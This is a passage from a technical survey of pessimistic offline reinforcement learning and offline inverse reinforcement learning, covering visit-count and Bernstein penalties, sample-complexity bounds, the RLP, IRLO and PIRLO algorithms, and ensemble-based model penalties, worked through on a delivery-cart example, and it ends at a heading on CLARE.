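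$$\Big|\Big(\hat r + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P\,\hat V\Big) - \Big(r + \gamma\sum_{s'}P\,\hat V\Big)\Big| \le b(s,a)$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi$ any policy to compare it with. With the penalty $b$ subtracted, the estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ is at most $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')]$. Applying this bound at each step of $\hat\pi$'s path gives $\hat V \le V^{\hat\pi}$, so the learned policy's true value is at least its estimated value.

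In the other direction, the estimate can be too low by at most $2b$ per step. Because $\hat V(s)$ is the maximum over actions, it is at least the estimate for the action that $\pi$ would take:

$$\hat V(s) \ge r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')] - 2b(s,\pi(s))$$

The true value satisfies $V^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

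$$V^\pi(s) - \hat V(s) \le 2b(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

The same inequality applies at the next state, and at the one after that. Adding up the discounted penalties along the path of $\pi$, averaging over starting states and using $\hat V \le V^{\hat\pi}$ gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,b(s,a)$$

The weights are the occupancy of $\pi$, so a pair that $\pi$ never visits contributes nothing, even if it is missing from the log and has a very large penalty. This is why single-policy coverage is enough. It isn't enough for an unpenalised learner, whose loss also includes errors along its own path, which it chose partly because those errors raised the path's estimated value. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss "spurious correlation" and prove that a valid penalty removes it. They call the remaining part,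 which comes from sparse data along the optimal policy's path, "intrinsic uncertainty".

### How much data the method needs

A rough calculation turns the inequality into a sample size. For rewards between 0 and 1, values reach at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a count-only penalty is about $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{1/N(s,a)}$, leaving out logarithms and constants. With $n$ recorded transitions, a pair that $\pi$ visits has a count of at least roughly $n\,d^\pi(s,a)/C$. If $\pi$ takes one action per state, the loss is then at most about

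$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}\,\sum_s\sqrt{d^\pi(s)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{SC}{n}}$$

where $S$ is the number of states. A loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $SC/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ transitions. A sharper penalty and a longer proof reduce the exponent of $1-\gamma$ from 4 to 3, as Chen and colleagues show. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that single power is worth a factor of 100.

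No method can do substantially better. Chen and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm given fewer than some constant times $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, there is an environment in which it misses the target $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/4. Their proof uses environments with two actions per state. In every state but one, the better action makes the system slightly more likely to stay in a rewarding state, and which action is better varies from one environment to the next. This difference is so small that an algorithm can't reliably identify the better action in enough of the states from a dataset below this size.

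The number of samples required can be much smaller than $S^2A$, the number of entries in the table of transition probabilities. A learner can therefore find a good policy from too little data to model the whole environment accurately.

When there are too many states to count visits, Jin and colleagues describe each pair by a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Their penalty is

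$$b(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{\text{data}}\phi\,\phi^\top$$

with $\beta$ a constant that sets its size. It is large when few recorded pairs resemble $(s,a)$ in their features. If every pair has a feature of its own, it reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}$, which is a visit-count penalty again. Given enough coverage of the optimal policy's path, the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ trajectories. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their guarantee up to factors of $d$ and the number of steps.

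The linearity assumption matters here. According to results Che lists, single-policy coverage is enough for offline learning with a manageable amount of data in linear environments of this kind, but not when the learner knows only that its class of functions can represent the value function of a single policy.

These theorems describe how data requirements grow, but they are a poor guide to actual dataset sizes. The discounted guarantee of Chen and colleagues has a factor of 140 in front of its square root. For the two-state cart without its ferry, more than 100 million recorded trips would be needed to guarantee a loss of at most 0.6 (a tenth of the best value), even ignoring the logarithm.

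### Hoeffding and Bernstein penalties

A count-only penalty must be large enough for the most variable outcomes possible. In the ferry example, it must allow for a trip ending somewhere worth as much as the island, even though all 500 recorded trips on the main road ended at the depot. The penalty after 500 trips is therefore about 1.3 per step, while each trip earns only 0.6. The main road's value drops to zero along with everything else, and the learner has no basis for choosing. The main road would need about 2,400 trips on each leg to keep a value above zero.

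Penalties based on Bernstein's inequality use the observed spread of outcomes. One standard version, for outcomes with range $R$ and sample variance $\hat v$, is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{2\hat v L}{N}} + \frac{7RL}{3(N-1)}$$

where $L$ is a logarithm like the one in the Hoeffding penalty. The second term guards against a small sample that happens to show no variation. Five successes out of five have a sample variance of zero, and without that term the learner would treat the success rate as certain.

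On the main road the destination never varies, so only the second term remains. After 500 trips it is about 0.5, less than the 0.6 that a trip earns. The main road keeps a value of about 0.9, the ferry and both shortcuts fall to zero, and the cart takes the main road. The estimate of 0.9 is far below the true value of 6, but the ranking of the actions is right.

The difference grows with the amount of data, because a penalty proportional to $1/N$ shrinks faster than one proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. By the inequality above, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.6 would take about 8,400 trips on each leg with the Bernstein penalty and about 950,000 with the Hoeffding penalty.

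Fixed destinations favour the Bernstein penalty most. The ferry succeeds one time in ten, so its outcomes are highly variable, and its Bernstein penalty is larger than its Hoeffding penalty until the log holds about 560 crossings. Even on the main road, the Hoeffding penalty is smaller below about 75 trips. Estimating variances therefore helps little when the main concern is pairs with five or ten visits.

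Authors also differ on how to penalize pairs with no visits. The basic algorithm in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives them the same count-only penalty as pairs with one visit. Chen and colleagues use a penalty as large as the highest possible value, so an unseen pair always gets a value of zero.

Both calculations for the cart treat the next states' values as fixed, but the learner estimates them from the same log. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoided this dependence in their analysis by using fresh data in every round of updates, which requires more data. Chen and colleagues let the algorithm reuse the whole dataset, and their proof handles the dependence by comparing the algorithm with versions of it that leave out part of the data.

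### Choosing the size of the penalty

The formulas guarantee safety in the worst case, so the penalties they give are usually larger than a particular problem needs. The table shows the effect of multiplying the penalty in the 21-action example by a constant. Its last column refers to an action with an observed average of 0.9.

| Multiplier | Logs in which a worse action wins | Trials the better action needs |
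|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 24 |
| 0.6 | under 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 8 |
| 0 | over 98% | any number |

A multiplier of 0.6 would clearly improve on the full penalty, but 0.5 would do very badly, because a rare action with five straight successes would then score higher than the well-tried one. The learner can't compute the table, since that requires the true success rates.

In supervised learning, people usually set a constant like the penalty multiplier by trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. In a single-step problem, an offline learner can do this for actions that appear often in the data. But the candidate multipliers differ mainly in how they treat rare actions, and the held-out data contain only a few trials of those.

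With many steps, the comparison becomes much harder. A standard way to evaluate a new policy on old data is importance sampling, which reweights each recorded trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it. Jiang and Xie show that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, the shortcut-out policy always takes the shortcut from the depot, while the driver took it on 2% of those trips, so each matching departure multiplies the weight by 50. A matching stretch of 20 trips, with ten such departures, has a weight of about $10^{17}$, and a log of 1,000 trips will almost certainly contain no such stretch. Methods that estimate value functions can avoid this growth, but they need their own coverage and modelling assumptions, so they aren't a neutral test of the penalty.

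Recent work has not removed the need to choose. Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, scores each action by

$$\mu_{\text{post}}(s,a) - \alpha\,\sigma_{\text{post}}(s,a)$$

where $\mu_{\text{post}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of a probability model fitted to the data, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. If that model were exactly right and its errors normally distributed, $\alpha = 1.64$ would give a 95% lower bound for a single pair. Guo calls the score a decision rule and notes that reading it as a valid lower confidence bound requires further statistical assumptions. The method also limits the choice to actions that the behaviour data support, so it does not rely on $\alpha$ alone.

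Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy. Where coverage is poor, he recommends reporting a range for a policy's value and delaying deployment until more data arrive. For the rare action in the example, about twenty more trials would help more than any choice of multiplier.

### Earlier deep-learning methods and later work

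Practical methods for neural networks came before most of this theory. Batch-constrained Q-learning, from 2019, limits the policy to actions like those in the dataset. Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, changes the training objective so that the network learns lower values for actions the data do not support. Neither needs a visit count, which would be useless in a large environment where almost every state is new. But unlike a confidence bound, neither explicitly links the size of the penalty to the probability of error.

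Later work has extended the explicit penalty to other kinds of algorithm, including pessimistic Q-learning, which Chen and colleagues also analyse. This algorithm goes through the log once, updates a single entry for each recorded transition, and subtracts a penalty based on the number of visits to that state-action pair so far. It saves memory by not storing a model of the environment, but it needs more data. The amount of data required by its guarantee grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ for a Hoeffding penalty, and with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for a Bernstein penalty when the target loss is small. Other researchers consider all the environments that are statistically consistent with the data and choose the policy whose worst-case performance across them is best, instead of subtracting a penalty from each pair.

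## Penalising rare pairs when inferring rewards from demonstrations

A log of demonstrations contains no rewards, so the learner has no average reward from which to subtract a penalty. Zhao and colleagues instead built a penalty from what the log does contain, which is the actions the expert took and where actions led. With their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), they gave the first proof that standard offline inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can work with an amount of data polynomial in the size of the environment.

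### Generating every feasible reward

Because the zero reward fits any demonstrations, RLP targets the whole feasible reward set. That set is infinite, so the algorithm needs a formula that generates it. Ng and Russell gave the underlying result in 2000, and Zhao and colleagues restate it as a "reward mapping" for undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$.

Pick any number $V_h(s)$ for each state at each step $h$, and any non-negative number $A_h(s,a)$ for each action there. The mapping turns them into the reward

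$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{expert never takes } a \text{ in } s\}$$

The last factor equals 1 if the expert never takes that action at that step and 0 otherwise. After the final step, $V_{H+1}$ is zero.

We can show that the expert is optimal under this reward by working backward from the last step. There, the expert's action earns $V_H(s)$ and any other action earns $V_H(s) - A_H(s,a)$, which is no better, so the maximum reward from state $s$ is $V_H(s)$. One step earlier, the reward plus the expected future value is $V_{H-1}(s)$ for the expert's action and $V_{H-1}(s) - A_{H-1}(s,a)$ for any other. The same argument applies at each step back to the first. So $V$ is the value function of the generated reward, and $A$, which the paper calls an advantage function, is the value lost by departing from the expert.

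Conversely, any reward that makes the expert optimal has a value function and a loss in value for each departure from the expert's actions, and putting these into the formula gives the same reward. Zhao and colleagues cap the absolute value of both functions at step $h$ at $H-h+1$, the most the remaining steps could earn. Within these limits, the mapping produces every feasible reward between −1 and 1, along with some outside that range.

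Suppose the delivery cart makes ten trips a day and the expert always takes the main road. Setting $V$ to 0.6 times the number of trips left, and $A$ to 0.2 for the shortcut, gives the true rewards of 0.6 for the main road and 0.4 for the shortcut. Setting both functions to zero gives a reward of 0 for either route. Setting $V$ to zero and $A$ to 1 for the shortcut gives 0 for the main road and −1 for the shortcut.

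### How Reward Learning with Pessimism works

RLP takes a log of $K$ trajectories produced by the behaviour policy, with feedback from the expert at each step. The expert either names the action they would have taken or says whether the recorded action is one they would ever take. If the expert produced the trajectories, the recorded actions serve as the feedback. The user also supplies a set $\Theta$ of candidate pairs $(V,A)$, an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and an error tolerance $\epsilon$.

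The algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities. For each step, state and action, it counts how often each next state followed and divides by the visit count $N_h(s,a)$. If the visit count is zero, it divides by 1 instead, so all the estimated probabilities for that pair are zero.

Next, RLP estimates the expert's support, meaning the actions that the expert takes with positive probability in each state. It includes an action only after the expert has named or approved it in that state. The only error it can make is therefore to miss an action, most likely one that the expert uses rarely. RLP then subtracts $A$ where it should not, which makes the estimated reward too low.

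RLP then computes a penalty $b_h(s,a)$ and outputs an estimated version of the mapping:

$$\hat r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{a \text{ not in estimated support}\} - b_h(s,a)$$

The output is a rule that gives a penalised reward for any $(V,A)$ in $\Theta$, and the user still has to choose which reward to optimise.

### The penalty, term by term

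The penalty has to be at least as large as the combined error from the estimated support and the estimated transitions. Writing $N$ for the visit count, or for 1 if the count is zero, it is

$$b_h(s,a) = C\,\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{L\,\hat v}{N}} + \frac{HL}{N} + \frac{\epsilon}{H}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}}\right),\; H\right\}$$

Here $C$ is a constant the proof does not specify, and $\hat v$ is the estimated variance of $V_{h+1}$ at the next state. The first term accounts for ordinary sampling error and is zero if the action always leads to states of equal value. Because the first term depends on $V$ through the square root of a variance, the set of penalised rewards need not be convex. The second term guards against errors from small samples, as in the Bernstein penalty for observed rewards.

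The third term accounts for an approximation in the proof, which checks a finite grid of value functions instead of all of them. The covering number $\mathcal N$ is the number of grid points needed to come within $\epsilon/H$ of every $V$ in $\Theta$. It enters the penalty through the factor $L = \log\mathcal N \times \log(HSA/\delta)$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The cap is $H$ because no value can exceed the number of steps.

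Take $H = 10$, $\hat v = 1$, $L = 5$ and $C = 1$, and ignore the tolerance terms. At 400 visits, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5}{400}} + \frac{50}{400} \approx 0.11 + 0.125 \approx 0.24$$

At 4 visits the two terms sum to $1.12 + 12.5 = 13.6$, which exceeds the cap, so the penalty is 10. The small-sample term is the larger of the two up to 500 visits. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, but the penalty stays above 1 until a pair has about 69 visits. A factor of 5 is also low, because $\log(HSA/\delta)$ alone is 6.7 for a two-state, two-action cart with ten trips a day and $\delta = 0.05$.

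Suppose the cart's driver logs 1,000 days of ten trips each. RLP counts visits separately for each step, so let the counts for the first trip of the day be 490, 10, 500 and 0, as in the earlier log. Each road has only one destination, which removes the variance term. The $V$ and $A$ that generate the true rewards give the following estimates for the first trip.

| State-action pair | Visits | Penalty | True reward | Estimate |
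|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot, main road | 490 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| depot, shortcut | 10 | 5 | 0.4 | −4.6 |
| shop, main road | 500 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| shop, shortcut | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | −4.2 |

The last row shows why unseen pairs need a large penalty. Its estimated transition probabilities are all zero, so the formula does not subtract the 5.4 that the remaining nine trips are worth. Without the penalty, the estimate would be 5.8.

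The penalty can also create preferences that the original reward lacks. With $V$ and $A$ both zero, RLP returns $-b_h(s,a)$, which is highest for the most visited pairs. Optimising this reward imitates whoever drove when the log was collected, whether that was the expert or a careless driver whose log the expert only commented on. This doesn't contradict the theory, since every policy is optimal under the zero reward, but it means the learned behaviour can depend heavily on the choice of $V$ and $A$.

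### Why the estimate must not exceed the true reward

Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards using an evaluation policy $\pi$. At each step, they take the absolute difference between $\pi$'s values under the two rewards and average it over the states $\pi$ reaches. The distance is the largest of these averages. A small distance means that $\pi$ has similar values under both rewards.

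That is not enough for planning. Suppose an estimated reward is correct except that it gives 1 instead of 0.4 to the shortcut from the shop. The main-road policy never takes that shortcut, so the distance for that policy is zero. A planner using the estimate would take the shortcut on five of the ten trips and lose 0.2 each time, a total of 1 out of a possible 6.

RLP prevents this with a second property, monotonicity: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated reward is at or below the true one for every step, state and action. Let $J(\pi; r)$ be the expected total reward of $\pi$ under $r$, let $\epsilon$ now be the distance between the two rewards along $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be a policy within $\epsilon'$ of optimal for the estimate $\hat r$. Then

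$$J(\hat\pi; r) \;\ge\; J(\hat\pi;\hat r) \;\ge\; J(\pi;\hat r) - \epsilon' \;\ge\; J(\pi; r) - \epsilon - \epsilon'$$

The first step uses monotonicity, the second step uses the near-optimality of $\hat\pi$, and the third step uses the small distance. The first step fails in the shortcut example. If $\pi$ falls short of the best policy by $\bar\epsilon$, the learned policy falls short by at most $\epsilon + \epsilon' + \bar\epsilon$. The published bound is slightly looser, with $2\bar\epsilon$ in place of $\bar\epsilon$.

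Large underestimates do no harm at pairs that $\pi$ avoids, such as the two shortcuts in the table. Jiang and Xie note the same asymmetry for observed rewards.

"True reward" here means only the reward that the same $V$ and $A$ would generate if the transitions and the expert's support were known exactly. Monotonicity protects against gaps in the data, but it does not ensure that the chosen $V$ and $A$ describe what the expert wanted.

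### How many trajectories the guarantee requires

For a general evaluation policy, the number of trajectories that RLP needs is on the order of

$$\frac{H^4\,S\,C^\star\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^2\,S\,C^\star}{\Delta\,\epsilon}$$

leaving out constants and some logarithms. $C^\star$ is the average concentrability coefficient, which compares the evaluation policy with the behaviour policy. The second term applies only if the expert names actions instead of approving recorded ones. $\Delta$ is then the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action they use at all, since an action that the expert takes once in a thousand visits needs thousands of visits to detect.

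If the evaluation policy is the expert's own and every reward generated from $\Theta$ lies between −1 and 1, the $H^4$ in the main term becomes $H^3$ and the method no longer needs a minimum $\Delta$. If the expert's policy is also the behaviour policy, $C^\star$ can be set to 1, and the main term becomes $H^3 S\log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$.

With $\Theta$ containing all possible pairs of functions, $\log\mathcal N$ is roughly $S$, and the general bound grows as $H^4S^2C^\star/\epsilon^2$. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can succeed on every problem with fewer than some constant times

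$$\frac{H^2\,S\,C^\star\min\{S,A\}}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories. If there are at least as many actions as states, the two bounds differ only by a factor of $H^2$ and logarithms. Otherwise the gap is $H^2S/A$. For the cart, with two states, two actions, ten trips and $C^\star$ close to 1, an error of 1 requires about 40,000 days of data by the general bound and 4,000 by the bound for the expert's own policy. The lower bound is 400. With 100 states and four actions, the upper and lower bounds would be 2,500 times apart. Zhao and colleagues attribute the $\min\{S,A\}$ factor to technicalities in how they constructed the hard problems, so at least part of the gap may come from the proof.

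In answer to the question in their title, they conclude that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning. For a short list of candidate pairs $(V,A)$, $\log\mathcal N$ is at most the logarithm of the list's length, and the bound resembles those for observed rewards. The extra factor of $S$ appears only if the estimate must be accurate for every possible value function at once.

### What offline data can determine

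Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, object to using the set generated by the reward mapping as the target, because it requires the expert to be optimal from every state, including states that the expert never reaches and for which the log may contain no data. They also consider RLP's rewards too weak a result, because these make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the behaviour policy is close enough to the expert's. Yet it is easy to construct a reward that makes the expert exactly optimal from the expert's actions alone, by assigning 0 to those actions and −1 to all others.

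Their feasible set instead contains every reward function under which the expert earns the highest expected total reward from the actual starting states. The set no longer depends on what the expert would do in states they never reach, but it still depends on how the environment responds to actions the expert doesn't take, because one of those actions might earn more.

The ferry from the shop is an example of this difficulty. Let $p$ be the probability that it arrives and $v$ the value of reaching the island. Taking the main road is optimal for the expert if $0.9\,p\,v \le 6$. As found earlier, this limits $v$ to about 67 at the true $p = 0.1$, and to 6.7 if the ferry always arrives. If the log contains no crossings, $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, and at $p = 0$ there is no upper limit on $v$.

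Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that can be determined from the data. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model consistent with unlimited data from the two policies. The super-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such model. In the ferry example, values up to 6.7 belong to both sets, and larger values belong only to the super-feasible set. The true feasible set always lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter pair can be learned from the same data.

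If all the data come from a deterministic expert, the sub-feasible set is narrow. Every reward in it gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because, in one of the possible models, an untried action leads exactly where the expert's action leads. The two actions then differ only in immediate reward, so the expert's must be at least as high.

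This rules out rewards that describe a sacrifice. A driver who stops to refuel gives up an immediate gain to avoid running out later, but the log contains no evidence that driving on wouldn't have filled the tank just as well. Lazzati and colleagues call this a "bitter lesson" because it brings IRL closer to copying actions. The restriction no longer holds once the learner knows where the other action leads, if that differs from where the expert's action leads. The learner can therefore learn more from a log that includes a few drivers running out of fuel than from a much larger log of perfect driving.

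### IRLO and PIRLO

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating these sets. Both use one dataset from a deterministic expert and another from a behaviour policy, which must have a nonzero probability of taking the expert's action in every state the expert visits.

IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) reads the expert's states and actions from the first dataset. It records which state-action pairs occur in the second dataset and estimates their transition probabilities. It treats these estimates as exact, allows any transition probabilities for all other pairs, and computes the two sets of rewards. Since the sets are infinite, a practical version tests whether a candidate reward belongs to each set by computing the highest and lowest values that each action could have under the permitted transition models.

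IRLO allows for uncertainty about pairs with no visits, but it treats an estimate from a single visit as exact. If the log contains one ferry crossing and it succeeded, IRLO estimates $p = 1$ and limits $v$ to 6.7 in both sets. Even the super-feasible set then excludes most of the values that are truly feasible.

PIRLO, the pessimistic version, corrects this by considering every transition model close enough to the estimated one at each recorded pair, measured by the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It excludes models in which the expert's actions lead to states missing from the expert's data. PIRLO's sub-feasible set contains only rewards that pass under all the remaining models, while its super-feasible set contains every reward that passes under at least one. The table shows the effect on the highest permitted value of $v$, using 95% Hoeffding ranges for $p$ in place of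 PIRLO's own formula.

| Crossings (arrivals) | IRLO, both sets | PIRLO, sub-feasible | PIRLO, super-feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | 6.7 | 6.7 | no limit |
| 100 (10) | 67 | 28 | no limit |
| 1,000 (100) | 67 | 47 | 117 |

In every row, PIRLO's sets lie on either side of the true limit of 67. The paper calls this property inclusion monotonicity, which means that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated sub-feasible set lies inside the true feasible set and the estimated super-feasible set contains it. An algorithm could achieve this by returning the empty set as the first estimate and the set of all rewards as the second, so the theorems also require both estimates to be accurate.

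Testing a reward exactly would mean checking one transition model at a time, which is a hard optimisation problem. PIRLO makes the test easier to compute by allowing different models for the two actions it compares. For the sub-feasible set, the lowest value of the expert's action must be at least as high as the highest value of the alternative. For the super-feasible set, the test compares the expert's highest value with the alternative's lowest. This makes the sub-feasible set smaller and the super-feasible set larger than necessary, so inclusion monotonicity still holds.

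The property needs more data. The main term in IRLO's requirement for the behaviour dataset is proportional to $H^3Z/\epsilon^2$, where $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy covers. PIRLO adds a term proportional to

$$\frac{H^6}{\rho_{\min}\,\epsilon^2}$$

with the same remaining factors. Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability with which the behaviour policy visits the expert's least-covered pair. For the ten-trip cart without its ferry, $Z$ is 30 and $\rho_{\min}$ is 0.49, which makes the additional term about 68 times the main one. These are upper bounds, and the paper has no lower bound to show whether the additional cost is unavoidable.

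PIRLO can check rewards that other methods produce. With high probability, it classifies each candidate as feasible, infeasible or undetermined given the amount of data available. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data with an interpretable reward.

### Comparing the two guarantees

RLP's pessimism lowers each reward so that a policy trained on the result performs well, while PIRLO's adjusts the boundaries of two sets of rewards so that any candidate reward it classifies is classified correctly. Once the expert's data cover every state the expert visits, a reward in PIRLO's sub-feasible set makes the expert exactly optimal with high probability. Such a reward may still be uninformative, for example if it assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. RLP turns any chosen $(V,A)$ into a reward ready for training, but the expert may be only nearly optimal under that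 reward, and may not be even nearly optimal if coverage is poor.

RLP's guarantee doesn't depend on pairs that the evaluation policy never visits, but IRLO and PIRLO must find out exactly which pairs the behaviour policy covers, including irrelevant ones. If a driver takes some road on a given step in one trajectory out of 10,000, a dataset needs about 30,000 trajectories to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. This requirement would disappear if the driver never took that road.

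Neither RLP nor PIRLO identifies the expert's actual reward. RLP's guarantee is more useful for training a policy in the same environment because it directly bounds the loss. PIRLO is better suited to auditing a proposed reward.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

*Reward Compatibility*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, questions whether learning the feasible set is practical in large environments. Their example has $S$ states and two actions. The reward must be the same value $\theta$ for the first action in every state, and zero for the second. If the expert always takes the first action, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in even one state, only $\theta = 0$ is feasible. The learner must therefore see the expert's choice in every state, even though the reward has only one unknown number.

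They propose measuring how far a reward is from making the expert optimal, not only whether it does. This shortfall is the best achievable value under that reward minus the expert's value. In the example, with all states equally likely, one exceptional state changes the shortfall by only $\theta/S$. Offline, because some transitions are unknown, the shortfall is again known only to within a range. If the log contains no ferry crossings and the island is worth 20, the expert's shortfall at the shop lies between 0 and $0.9 \times 20 - 6 = 12$. If the island is worth 7, the shortfall is at most 0.3. PIRLO would classify both rewards as undetermined, although the second is nearly certain to be acceptable. Accepting a small shortfall also readmits some of the rewards that the bitter lesson excludes.

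The offline algorithm in *Reward Compatibility*, CATY-OFF-IRL, does not require the behaviour policy to cover the expert's actions. But like IRLO, it treats its estimate of a pair's transitions as exact once that pair has been recorded, so one lucky ferry crossing would mislead it. The amount of data it needs is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest pair that the behaviour policy covers. The algorithm also works only in environments small enough to count visits to each pair.

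Imperfect demonstrators can supply some of the coverage that a single expert cannot. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues keep only the rewards that are consistent with every demonstrator's declared limit on suboptimality. Each limit is a linear constraint, so the set of remaining rewards is convex, and adding a demonstrator never enlarges it. Suppose the existing demonstrators cover $n$ state-action pairs, and a new one spends a share $\alpha$ of the time on pairs that none of them visited. If rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, the set is certain to shrink when the new demonstrator's declared limit is below $\alpha/n$.

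A reward of $1/n$ for each pair already covered and zero for the rest explains this condition. All the existing demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so the old data can't exclude it. The new demonstrator loses $\alpha/n$ under it, which is more than the declared limit allows. Data on unvisited pairs can thus exclude rewards that merely favour pairs already in the log. The result depends on the declared limits being accurate, because a poor demonstrator declared to be nearly optimal could exclude the true reward.

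Even when the feasible set is known exactly, one still has to choose which reward to use, particularly in a new environment where feasible rewards lead to different actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the average of a bounded part of the set. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so planning with the average reward gives the policy with the lowest average loss. For example, if an expert makes a single choice between a main road and a shortcut, each with a reward between −1 and 1, and picks the main road, the feasible rewards form a triangle whose average is 1/3 for the main road and −1/3 for the shortcut. In longer tasks, averaging over all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some expert policies before any data are seen, so Lazzati and Metelli use a different bounded set to remove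 this bias. Their algorithm estimates the average from expert demonstrations alone.

They also discuss minimising the worst loss over the feasible set, which they consider possibly too cautious and generally hard to compute. A cruder form of pessimism would assign each pair the lowest reward that any feasible function gives it. This fails because a constant reward of −1 is always feasible, so every pair would get −1. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* gives a similar example for choosing among a language model's responses. The lowest consistent reward is zero for both responses in the example, so it can't be used to identify a good one. RLP avoids the problem by computing a separate lower estimate for each $(V,A)$.

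Another way to deal with thin coverage is to assume that the expert explores enough to avoid it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies learning a policy directly from an optimal expert, and proves that a lower bound for offline learners no longer applies under this assumption. Even then, the existing algorithm SPOIL needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $C_\infty^4/\epsilon^4$, among other factors, where $C_\infty$ bounds how much more often any policy the algorithm might output visits a state than the expert does. Doubling $C_\infty$ multiplies the data requirement by 16. Because the condition covers every policy that the algorithm might output, it is much closer to all-policy coverage than to the single-policy coverage that RLP needs, and a consistently good expert is unlikely to meet it.

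## Penalties from a learned model of the environment

Counting visits works only when states recur. If the cart's log recorded its exact position, speed and load, nearly every visit count would be one or zero. Walking robots have the same problem, and their states have many more dimensions. For such tasks, researchers often train neural networks to predict the next state, let the policy practise inside this learned model, and penalise state-action pairs for which the model's predictions seem unreliable.

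### Ensembles and density ratios

An ensemble is a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random values. Member $i$ predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean $\mu_i(s,a)$ and covariance $\Sigma_i(s,a)$. Plentiful data forces the members to agree, and elsewhere they tend to differ. Suppose five members predict a robot's next speed as 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 for a familiar pair, and as 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 for an unfamiliar one. The standard deviations are 0.06 and 2.4. The learner can use this disagreement as the uncertainty $u$ in a penalised reward:

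$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula and says that methods in the style of MOPO, an influential algorithm from 2020, typically measure $u$ by disagreement. The two reward-learning methods described below instead took a different measure from MOPO, the largest spread that any single member predicts:

$$u(s,a) = \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F$$

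The subscript $F$ denotes the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) explains that an ensemble separates randomness within each model from differences between models. After a million recorded crossings of the ferry that arrives one time in ten, the models' predictions would be almost identical, but each model would still predict a wide spread of outcomes. A penalty on predicted spread therefore also lowers the score of risky actions that the data cover well.

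In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a legged robot's policy trained without a penalty earned more reward inside the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger $\lambda$ lowered the imagined reward and narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated results. *WOMBET* (2026) proves that the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return, but the proof assumes that $u$ is at least as large as the model's error at every state-action pair. Hoeffding's inequality supplies such a bound for visit counts, but ensembles have no equivalent.

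The other substitute is a density ratio, which is how often the policy visits a pair in rollouts (trajectories simulated by the model) divided by how often the pair occurs in the data. A learner can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish the two sources. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a pair a 90% chance of coming from a rollout, the estimated ratio is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The estimate is least reliable where the ratio is large, because the data has few pairs there to correct it. *BiCQL-ML* raises this objection to ValueDICE, an imitation method based on density ratios.

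### How CLARE learns a conservative reward

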